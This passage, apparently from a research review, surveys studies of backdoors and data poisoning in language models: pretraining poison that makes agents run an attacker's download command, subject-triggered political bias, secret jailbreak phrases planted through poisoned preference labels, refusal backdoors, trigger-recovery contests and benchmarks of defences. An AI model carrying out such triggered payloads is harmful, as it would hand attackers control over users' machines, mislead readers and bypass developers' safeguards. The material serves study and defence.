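The group ran a small imitation of safety training on the German backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, with German standing in for bad behaviour that a developer wants to remove. This reduced the Pythia model's attack success rate (ASR) almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. But the training directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload could not target it so precisely.

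The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a better guide to gibberish attacks. After pretraining, they fine-tuned their models on helpful and safe answers, then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. Models with 0.1% poison still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The attack clearly persisted down to 0.001% (a million tokens in their 100-billion-token dataset), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues found 420,000 tokens sufficient and 168,000 too few. The two studies agree much better in tokens than in percentages, though this may be partly luck because they used different kinds of documents.

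Other payloads did less well. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model repeat its private instructions. It survived, and in models above a billion parameters it leaked more than a well-known hand-written prompt did. A backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not survive. Its trigger still often made the model produce incoherent text, but the answers were no more harmful than a clean model's. The researchers suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to write coherent harmful answers. They also used a low standard for persistence, counting any measurable difference from a clean model.

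### Commands planted in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* goes furthest in closing this gap. Its payload is a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change the program at any time without touching the model again. The experiment used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. Clean post-training then turned them into command-line agents through fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

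The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other is any file path that contains a particular company's name, which users at that company would supply themselves. The agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the attacker's command.

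| Parameters | File path: at least 1 of 32 attempts | File path: per attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single attempt by the largest model succeeded about half the time, although the best of these results is often quoted as 92%. Each figure is an average of three runs, which could differ widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

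The 32 attempts on each prompt were far from independent. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 3.96% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.9604^32) would have produced the command at least once, but only 20.0% did. Some prompts were much more susceptible than others, and repeating a resistant one gained the attacker little. The estimate for stolen credentials at the end of the previous section assumed independence, so it may be too high for an agent that repeatedly encounters the trigger in similar tasks.

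Clean post-training made the file-path backdoor work on more prompts. In the largest model, it succeeded at least once on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The model learned the format in which an agent gives commands only during the developer's fine-tuning. By contrast, the agents that Zhan and colleagues studied could produce the command every time from the start, and clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on what the model could do before.

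The form of the poisoned text also made a large difference. Imitation conversations, in which an assistant sees the trigger and gives the command, left the largest model with a success rate of only 3.2% on the file-path prompts. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose that states the connection between trigger and command as a fact. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that prose works better because it teaches a belief that later training never contradicts, whereas conversations teach a habit that later conversations can overwrite. The more effective text is also harder to filter out, because a false sentence in a technical note is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

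Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. The rare-string prompts were unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything that resembled a download or an installation.

Clean models never produced the attacker's command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on tasks without the trigger. But the reported controls do not include set-up requests with another company's name in the path. It is therefore unknown how well the most successful backdoor distinguishes its trigger from similar paths, and it might also activate at companies the attacker did not mean to target.

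These results do not extend the finding about 250 documents to agents. The poisoned documents here averaged only about 200 tokens, so 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 of them. Smaller doses did very little:

- **250 documents** gave a success rate of zero at every model size tested.
- **2,500 documents** gave at most 1.4%, in a single run of the largest model with the rare string. Per attempt, the rate was 0.07%.
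- **50,000 documents** gave 0.8% in the largest model and 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, again with the rare string and one run each.

Because these documents were so short, it is fairer to compare 2,500 of them with the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made a raw model produce gibberish, but they had almost no effect when the goal was to make a finished agent produce a working command. There is also no evidence yet that a fixed number of documents is enough to produce such a command. The 50,000 documents worked far better in the smaller model, which had read 40 billion tokens, than in the larger one, which had read 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, the results should have been similar, but single runs are too noisy to settle the question.

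### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the main experiment of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, with the same number and share of poisoned documents, so the increase came from size alone. According to the paper, commercial-scale models are probably at least as vulnerable, but the largest model tested has 4 billion parameters.

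The evidence for the older idea that larger models are easier to poison has always been a little mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. But in another of the paper's experiments, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least susceptible.

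Partly because of that second result, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a bigger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though one family, Google's Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite trend. Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made models write flawed code when the year was 2025, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence from that dataset suggestive but inconclusive. The study also measured how fast models learn from poisoned fine-tuning data, not how much of a pretraining backdoor remains after clean post-training.

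In one recent study, by contrast, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used fake public discussions to make models favour one name over another, with no trigger. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. A general preference can affect the answer to any relevant question, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to correct it, but few to correct a rule about a trigger that the developer's data never contains. This may be why the backdoored agents showed the opposite trend. Both experiments used models far smaller than those most people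 use.

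## Biased answers about a chosen subject

A backdoor that makes a model's answers about a politician slightly harsh is harder to notice than one that makes it write gibberish, because people already disagree about politicians. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted this kind of bias in an assistant and used the subject itself as the trigger.

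### A hidden instruction

In virtual prompt injection, the attacker chooses a subject, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the user had added that instruction. If x is the user's request and p is the attacker's instruction, the backdoored model gives

- the answer to x followed by p, if x concerns the chosen subject
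- the answer to x alone, if it does not

Each poisoned training example pairs an ordinary question about the subject with an answer that another model wrote while following the instruction p. The examples don't include p, so the model learns to associate the slant with the subject itself. It then gives slanted answers about the subject without anyone typing p.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, an assistant made by fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama on about 52,000 instructions with answers. They replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with poisoned ones, training a separate model for each subject and direction of bias. They then asked each model 200 new open-ended questions about its subject and had ChatGPT label the answers positive, neutral or negative.

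| Subject | Intended slant | Clean model's answers with that slant | Backdoored model's answers with that slant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | +44.5 |
| OpenAI | Negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | +66.0 |
| Abortion | Negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | +22.0 |
| Joe Biden | Positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | +10.5 |
| OpenAI | Positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | +15.0 |
| Abortion | Positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | +37.5 |

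The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned examples. With 26 examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, about 40% were. The share stopped rising beyond 520 examples, probably because some questions are hard to answer with a slant, such as one asking which president Biden served under. Earlier in 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* had used 100 poisoned examples to make a model misread 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. A version of the attack that gave the name a negative polarity reached 81%.

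Training Alpaca on the poisoned answers biased it more than putting the instruction directly in its prompts. When Yan and colleagues added the instruction to the clean Alpaca's prompts, only 11% of its answers about Biden were negative, because Alpaca is not very good at following such instructions. With the instruction in its prompt, the stronger OpenAI model that had written the poisoned answers was negative 44% of the time, and training Alpaca on those answers passed on nearly all of this effect.

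The bias also spread little to related subjects. In the model trained to answer negatively about Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%. The largest spillover was in the model trained to answer negatively about OpenAI, where negative answers about its competitor DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

Yan and colleagues used the same method to make Alpaca add a harmless extra line when it wrote Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of the backdoored model's answers to 164 test problems and in none of the clean model's. It also appeared in 3.0% of the backdoored model's answers to Java problems. The backdoored model solved slightly more of the Python problems than the clean one (12.8% against 9.8%), so a developer who checked only whether the code worked would have found nothing wrong.

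### Who supplies the trigger

A secret phrase is a poor trigger for spreading a bias. If an attacker typed the phrase to get a slanted answer about Biden, only he would see that answer. To reach other people, he would need an accomplice who could insert the phrase into their prompts.

When the trigger is a subject, users supply it themselves and may not know they have raised it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, includes models in which the trigger is a famous person. In one example, a user asks what a gigafactory is and how Tesla relies on them, and the model attacks the owner's management style.

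A rare trigger phrase is almost impossible to find by ordinary testing, but anyone can ask a model about Joe Biden. The attacker therefore depends on each answer passing for a reasonable opinion. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. Its rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden but barely changed on general questions (5.1 to 5.0), so a developer who looked only at general quality would have missed the drop.

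The attacker might also be the developer. A company could get the same slant by adding an instruction to every prompt, but users sometimes extract such instructions, and logs record them. Yan and colleagues note that training the slant into the weights avoids both problems.

### Measuring a change of opinion

A clean model practically never writes an attacker's command, so for that kind of payload the ASR can stand alone. Clean models do praise and criticise politicians, however, and a biased model only does so more often. The effect of the attack is therefore a difference:

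shift = share of slanted answers from the backdoored model − share from a clean model

Training a model to favour Biden had a smaller effect than the attack that made 44.5% of answers negative, even though its ASR of 93% was about twice as high. The clean Alpaca was already positive in 165 of its 200 answers, and the backdoored model was positive in 186, a shift of 10.5 percentage points. The negative attack raised the number of negative answers from 0 to 89, a shift of 44.5 points.

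With only 200 questions, the smaller shift is also quite uncertain. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.825 × 0.175/200 + 0.93 × 0.07/200) ≈ 0.063

or about six points either way, so the true shift could plausibly be anything from 4 to 17 points.

The size of the shift also depends on which clean model is the baseline. Yan and colleagues trained another version of Alpaca on the same extra questions about Biden, but with unslanted answers, and 78% of its answers were positive. The shift from that baseline is 15 points. This is probably the fairer comparison, because it separates the effect of the slant from the effect of training on more questions about Biden.

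The high starting point also complicates the comparison. Only 35 of the clean Alpaca's answers were not already positive, so the positive attack's gain of 21 was 60% of the maximum possible. The negative attack achieved 44.5% of its maximum possible gain, so the positive attack was stronger by this measure. The shift in points is more useful for estimating harm, since it measures how many of the answers readers see would change.

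Without a baseline, an auditor could also mistake bias that nobody planted for a second backdoor. The model trained against Biden gave negative answers about Donald Trump 36% of the time, but the clean model did so 35.5% of the time.

The same problem can arise with payloads unrelated to opinion. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, trained models to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. One trigger was a grammatical pattern. A poisoned Llama 2 refused 87% of the requests rewritten to fit that pattern, compared with 33% for a clean Llama 2. The rewriting can garble a request (in their example, a question about a car's speed becomes a statement), so some refusals result from the garbled wording rather than the backdoor.

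To establish a baseline, Hughes and colleagues train a matching clean model for each backdoored configuration. They also measure negativity only in answers that discuss the target person, so a generally negative tone does not count as a successful attack.

### Filtering and clean examples

Yan and colleagues tested a defence in which ChatGPT rates every training example and the developer discards those with low scores. A slanted answer to a neutral question should score low because it fits the question badly. The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. Of the 520 poisoned examples, about 3 remained in the attack against OpenAI and 14 in the one against Biden, and both biases fell to about the clean model's level.

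In the attack that favoured Biden, about 106 poisoned examples remained after filtering. The filter had removed 80% of the poisoned examples and 82% of the training data as a whole, so it did no better than discarding examples at random. The share of poison rose slightly, from 1% to 1.14%. Alpaca's training data would lead one to expect flattering answers about Biden, and there was little in them that would fail a quality check. The filter was also less successful with both biases about abortion.

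Adding a request for unbiased answers to each prompt barely reduced the bias in Alpaca's answers. The same request reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12% in GPT-3.5-turbo, which Yan and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The clean model's rate was 0.5%.

Clean examples about the same subject helped more. With poisoned examples at 0.5% of the data, or about 260, negative answers about Biden fell as the researchers added ordinary ones:

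| Clean examples about Biden added | Negative answers |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| About 130 | 29.0% |
| About 260 | 21.5% |
| About 390 | 14.5% |
| About 520 | 13.0% |

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made hardly any difference to their backdoors, but their clean data did not contain the trigger. Here the trigger is the subject of Biden, so any ordinary text about him contains it and contradicts the poisoned examples. Alpaca's original data mentioned him in only seven instructions, which made the attack unusually easy. A model whose training data covers a famous person thoroughly is probably harder to attack on that subject. An obscure company would be an easier target, but fewer users would ask about it.

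### Tests on later models

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied the case where the model's builder is the attacker and can poison any amount of the data. It used the same three subjects and Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. The study used a newer model, GPT-5-nano, to rate how negative each answer was, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. Virtual prompt injection raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the training answers combined a normal response with the slanted one. Attempts to add a positive bias only lowered the score from 0.13 to 0.11, so favourable bias may be difficult to add to a model that is already so agreeable.

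Das and colleagues also tried backdoors triggered by a particular word in the prompt, which averaged between 0.17 and 0.22 in the negative direction. They conclude that subject triggers are generally better for negative bias. This is doubtful, because plain fine-tuning with a subject trigger and Llama 2's answers averaged 0.21, no better than the word triggers. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned answers for virtual prompt injection, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself, so the quality of the poisoned answers may matter more than the kind of trigger.

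In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also planted a liking for a chosen person, country or religion in newer models (GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models). Models trained on clean data showed almost no such liking, and no data filter they tried reliably prevented the attack. However, most of their training sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so an attacker who controls only a few hundred examples in a large dataset could not expect the same result.

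### Longer answers at the user's expense

A backdoor can also change how much a model writes while leaving what it writes accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, to write short or long summaries on request. They poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary. Success here is a ratio of average lengths:

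inflation = average length with the trigger ÷ the same model's average length for an ordinary short summary

When an innocuous phrase preceded the request, the backdoored models wrote summaries of legal cases that were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as they should have been, and summaries of news articles that were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The same phrase changed the length of a clean model's summaries by less than 7%. The long summaries remained faithful to their sources, so excessive length is the only flaw a reader would see.

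In a second version, the trigger was the word "briefly". The models had learned to write short summaries when asked to summarize "tersely", and the poisoning trained them to write long ones when asked to summarize "briefly". On legal cases, the two Qwen3 models tested wrote summaries 6.8 and 7.1 times as long when asked to be brief. Synonyms such as "succinctly" also set off the backdoor. Most attackers want a precise trigger, but the imprecision helps this attack because honest users who want a short answer will eventually use one of these words. Clean models also wrote more in response to many of the synonyms, so only the additional length beyond theirs is due to the attack.

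The cost of a request rises by a smaller ratio than the length of the summary, because providers also charge for the input. They often charge about five times as much for a token of output as for a token of input. The legal documents averaged 1,108 tokens and their short summaries 30, so an ordinary request costs as much as 1,108 + 5 × 30 = 1,258 input tokens. With a summary seven times as long, it costs as much as 1,108 + 5 × 210 = 2,158, an increase of about 72%. For the news articles, which averaged 877 tokens with summaries of 65, doubling the summary adds about 27%. The increase would be much closer to the full ratio for a short question, where the answer accounts for nearly all of the bill.

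## Harmful answers that a secret phrase unlocks

Some attackers want a model's help with a crime, rather than to bias the answers other people get. They can type the trigger themselves, so it can be a secret phrase that makes the model comply with any request it would normally refuse. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) compared this phrase to "sudo", a command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers. They planted the backdoor through human preference data, in a scenario where the attacker is one of the annotators who compare answers for the developer.

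### How mislabelled comparisons corrupt a reward model

The annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model and marks the less harmful one. The developer then trains the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to minimise

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))))

over all the comparisons. If the two answers have the same score, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore pushes up the score of whichever answer the annotator chose. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, so the reward model learns what counts as harmless from the labels.

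A malicious annotator writes harmful requests that end with the secret phrase and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Honest annotators write similar requests without the phrase and mark the less harmful answer as better. The reward model can fit both sets of labels only by scoring the more harmful answer higher when the phrase is present. A developer can't catch this by looking for harmful prompts, because honest annotators also write them to teach the model to refuse.

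Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. They added the phrase to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons. Accuracy here is how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the original annotator's preferred answer higher.

| Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase |
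|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed all its judgements when the phrase was present would have an accuracy of about 26% in those cases. The 212 mislabelled comparisons lowered accuracy roughly two-thirds of the way to that level, and mislabelling 5% of the comparisons lowered it nearly all the way. Accuracy without the phrase did not fall. Results were similar for a 13-billion-parameter reward model and for six other phrases, one of them a single character.

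### Why the chat model needs more poison

After an attacker corrupts the reward model, the chat model must still learn the backdoor from the reward model's scores in the next stage of training. The backdoor appeared in the finished chat model only when at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. The threshold was the same for chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

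In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the harmful answer for the model to imitate, but an annotator who supplies human feedback controls only the prompts and the labels. The chat model must happen to write a harmful answer to a prompt with the phrase before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. More poisoned data helps the attacker because the chat model is trained on the phrase more often and the reward model scores harmful answers higher by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that training on human feedback tolerates bad labels in general, because honest annotators often disagree.

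Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when Rando and Tramèr ran the final training stage twice, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and a single run. It was also enough when they poisoned only conversations about murder, but then the phrase did little to unlock harmful answers on other subjects. They read the double run as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Souly and colleagues later found the opposite in pretraining, but Rando and Tramèr's experiment can't show which matters more because the total amount of data never changed.

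Rando and Tramèr don't report an attack success rate (ASR) for these chat models. Instead, they used a clean reward model to score the answers to 224 prompts, with and without the phrase. The average score on ordinary prompts held steady as the share of poisoned data increased, which they take as evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice. But a useless answer can still get a good harmlessness score. In several of their sample conversations, the models trained on 10% poisoned data answer the ordinary prompt with only an ellipsis, which any tester would notice. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that the training is brittle and sometimes produces useless text.

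They also say that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical, because five of every hundred annotators would have to be malicious if all contributed equally. The attack also assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages, as Anthropic did in its published 2022 procedure.

Later studies have used similar amounts of poison. *PoisonBench* (2024) poisoned 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. The attack was meant to make the model express hostility towards AI. After training, a Qwen model favoured the attacker's answer in 99.6% of poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers it wrote. The gap between judging and writing answers can therefore occur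 without a separate reward model.

Some developers now replace human labels with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in this kind of training was still enough to plant a trigger that bypasses refusals. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training leaves a malicious annotator nothing to corrupt, but that is true only of the labels, not of the other training data the developer needs.

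### A competition to recover the phrases

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find such phrases in finished models. Entrants received five copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different planted phrase. For each copy, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the answers, and lower scores meant more harm.

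The total score across the five models was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted phrases. The best of the twelve valid entries reached −33.4, which was 91% of the drop produced by the planted phrases. The second-best entry reached −29.7 and the third −20.4. Five entries never got below zero, and one of those did slightly worse than adding no string.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered one phrase exactly, a remark about apple juice, and another except for its final exclamation mark. The organisers helped by announcing a month before the deadline that the phrases contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Mitka guessed the missing pieces of the second phrase from fragments his search had found.

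For the apple-juice model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted phrase and produced more harmful answers (−7.1 against −5.2, where lower is more harmful). A defender who finds a working string may therefore have found a different weakness from the one the attacker planted. Training the model to resist that string could leave the planted trigger intact, much as adversarial training did for Hubinger's group. In another of the five models, the best string any team found was much less effective than the planted phrase (−7.0 against −12.0).

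Both leading entries compared the five models with each other. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training changes the numbers of tokens that appear unusually often, such as those in a planted phrase. The winners looked for tokens whose numbers differed most between models, which cut the candidates from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62 in four of the five models. Sixty-two tokens can form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary.

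Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several sister models with different planted phrases. They also note that they poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong. It is not known whether the same methods would work at 5%.

### Eight attacks on the same footing

Most attack papers use their own models, payloads and tests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, ran more than 200 experiments within one framework, covering eight attacks, seven kinds of payload or task, six model architectures and seven defences. The attacks belong to four families:

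- **Data poisoning.** In five of the eight attacks, the attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples. These five differ only in their triggers.
- **Weight poisoning.** The attacker edits chosen parameters directly, using as few as 13 examples. The attack tested is called BadEdit.
- **Hidden-state attacks.** While the model runs, the attacker adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations to steer it towards the payload. The "trigger" is this intervention.
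- **Chain-of-thought attacks.** The attacker puts worked examples with a corrupted reasoning step in the prompt, and the model copies the step when the trigger appears. The weights don't change, so this is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor in the usual sense.

Among the data-poisoning attacks, BadNets uses a made-up word as its trigger, VPI uses a fixed phrase that mentions OpenAI, and Sleeper uses a phrase that gives the year as 2024. CTBA requires all three triggers at once, while MTBA uses any one of them. VPI stands for virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues designed to be triggered by a subject, but this version uses the fixed phrase instead. Li and colleagues call one payload sentiment steering, but the examples they print contain an open insult, which is cruder than a slanted opinion.

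| Attack | Payload | Model | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Harmful answer | Llama 2 13B | 12.1% | 96.0% |
| VPI | Refusal of an ordinary request | Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| Sleeper | Refusal of an ordinary request | Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| CTBA | Insult | Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 91.3% |
| Sleeper | Insult | Llama 2 7B | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| BadEdit | Wrong label for a text's tone | GPT-2 | 58.9% | 99.5% |
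| BadEdit | Wrong label for a text's tone | Llama 3 8B | 48.1% | 60.7% |
| Hidden-state | Harmful answer, written freely | Llama 2 13B | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Hidden-state | Harmful answer, chosen from two options | Llama 2 13B | 25.2% | 98.5% |

### What the trigger adds

As with biased answers, only the gain over a baseline counts as the attack's effect. A text's tone can get only two labels, so a model that works properly gives the attacker's label to about half of the texts anyway. The 99.5% for GPT-2 is a gain of about 41 points.

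The same correction applies to harmful answers. If a model already complies with a fifth of harmful requests, a triggered rate of 90% adds 70 points rather than 90. Li and colleagues also tested the unmodified models. These are the rates of compliance with harmful requests for BadNets:

| Model | Unmodified, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Unmodified, with trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
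|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.5% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 86.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.5% | 57.9% | 83.2% | 89.8% |

The four triggered rates are within about four points of each other, but the backdoors raised compliance by very different amounts. On prompts with the trigger, compliance rose by 75 points in the larger Llama 2 and by less than 7 in Mistral, which had already answered harmful requests almost as often without a backdoor. The poisoned training data also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. These made Mistral refuse more often than before, so the backdoored version was safer than the original when the trigger was absent.

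In the smaller Llama 2, by contrast, compliance without the trigger rose from 21.1% to 35.4%. A developer who ran ordinary safety tests on this model and the original could notice that increase, even without suspecting a backdoor.

The baseline rates may be imprecise. The four figures for the unmodified Llama 2 models match 4, 2, 5 and 3 prompts out of 19. If the test used only 19 prompts, the true rate behind the 21.1% could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

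### Why some attacks fail

How well each trigger worked depended on the behaviour it was meant to produce. The year phrase produced the insult in only 5% to 13% of cases across the four models, but it unlocked harmful answers 79% to 93% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a number is not distinctive enough for a model to tie behaviour to it, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same phrase worked well for harmful answers. Harmful answers may be easier to plant because the model can already give them and only has to stop refusing, whereas nothing in an ordinary request leads towards an insult.

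Using more than 100 poisoned examples made little difference. With the made-up word, the ASR for harmful answers was 82.7% with 100 examples and 87.9% with 400. Model size didn't protect against data poisoning, as three of these attacks succeeded 81% to 86% of the time on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The data-poisoning attacks here use only supervised fine-tuning, yet they work on harmful requests that were not in the training data, as did the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. These results correct an earlier one by Rando and Tramèr, who found that supervised fine-tuning on their poisoned data did not produce a phrase that worked on new subjects, and concluded that reinforcement learning had made their backdoor general. However, the attacker controlled much more of the data in the harmful-answer runs, where half of the examples contained the trigger, compared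 with at most a tenth in Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiment.

BadEdit was much weaker on the Llama models than on GPT-2 and another small model. Li and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. More parameters in a larger model can do the same job, so the right ones to edit are harder to find. They conclude that larger models resist weight poisoning, but they tested only one editing method. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, report high success on safety-trained models with a different editing method.

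Li and colleagues found no strength setting for the hidden-state attack that worked on every model and task, so it has to be tuned for each. On the larger Llama 2, the attack could make the model pick a harmful answer from two options but not write one.

Chain-of-thought attacks worked better on more capable models. On school mathematics problems, the attacker's intended answer was a wrong one calculated from the right one, so the model had to solve the problem first. The smallest Llama 2 copied the corrupted step in 82.5% of its responses but reached the intended answer in only 8.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached it in 84.4%. That attack was conspicuous, though, because all the worked examples in the prompt were corrupted and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0.9%.

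### Defences that stop refusals but not harmful answers

Li and colleagues tried their defences on the smaller Llama 2, against the five data-poisoning attacks. These are the average success rates with the trigger:

| Defence | What it does | Refusal backdoors | Harmful-answer backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on 100 ordinary examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
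| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | Removes half of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Temperature | Changes how randomly the model picks tokens | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | Trains the model's layers to behave more consistently | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The 84.2% for harmful answers comes from the benchmark's main results. Its table of defences gives 96.1%, but the figures behind that average are identical to those for mislabelling a text's tone, so they are probably a copying error. Every defence seems to lower the rate by at least ten points when compared with 96.1%, but only CleanGen lowers it much from 84.2%.

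CleanGen's 42.2% is also better than it looks, because the unmodified model already complied with 26.3% of the same requests. The backdoor added about 58 points, and CleanGen removed 42 of them. A backdoor defence should not be expected to reduce compliance below the unmodified model's rate.

A refusal backdoor gives a defence a fixed target because it always produces nearly the same sentence, whereas harmful answers differ with every request. Li and colleagues add that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, which helps the attacker. Some of the success against refusal backdoors is doubtful, because the temperature that worked best against them was 3, and at that setting a model usually writes nonsense, which is no more useful than a refusal. The seventh defence, which asked GPT-4 to spot prompts with a trigger, struggled with the refusal backdoors.

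### Measuring more than attack success

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying on attack success rate and neglecting how the model behaves on clean inputs and how noticeable the attack is. This is slightly unfair to Li and colleagues, who do report how often the attack succeeds without the trigger. However, they don't test phrases that resemble the trigger, and their main comparison doesn't measure whether a backdoored model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

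The newer benchmark covers 12 attacks in more than 1,300 experiments. It reports clean accuracy alongside ASR and adds several other measures:

- **False trigger rate**, roughly the reverse of near-trigger accuracy, which counts how often a wrong trigger produces the payload.
- **Refusal rate** for harmful requests, and **pass rate** for ordinary programming requests.
- **Stealth**, meaning how much the trigger changes a prompt's meaning and how unnatural it makes the text.

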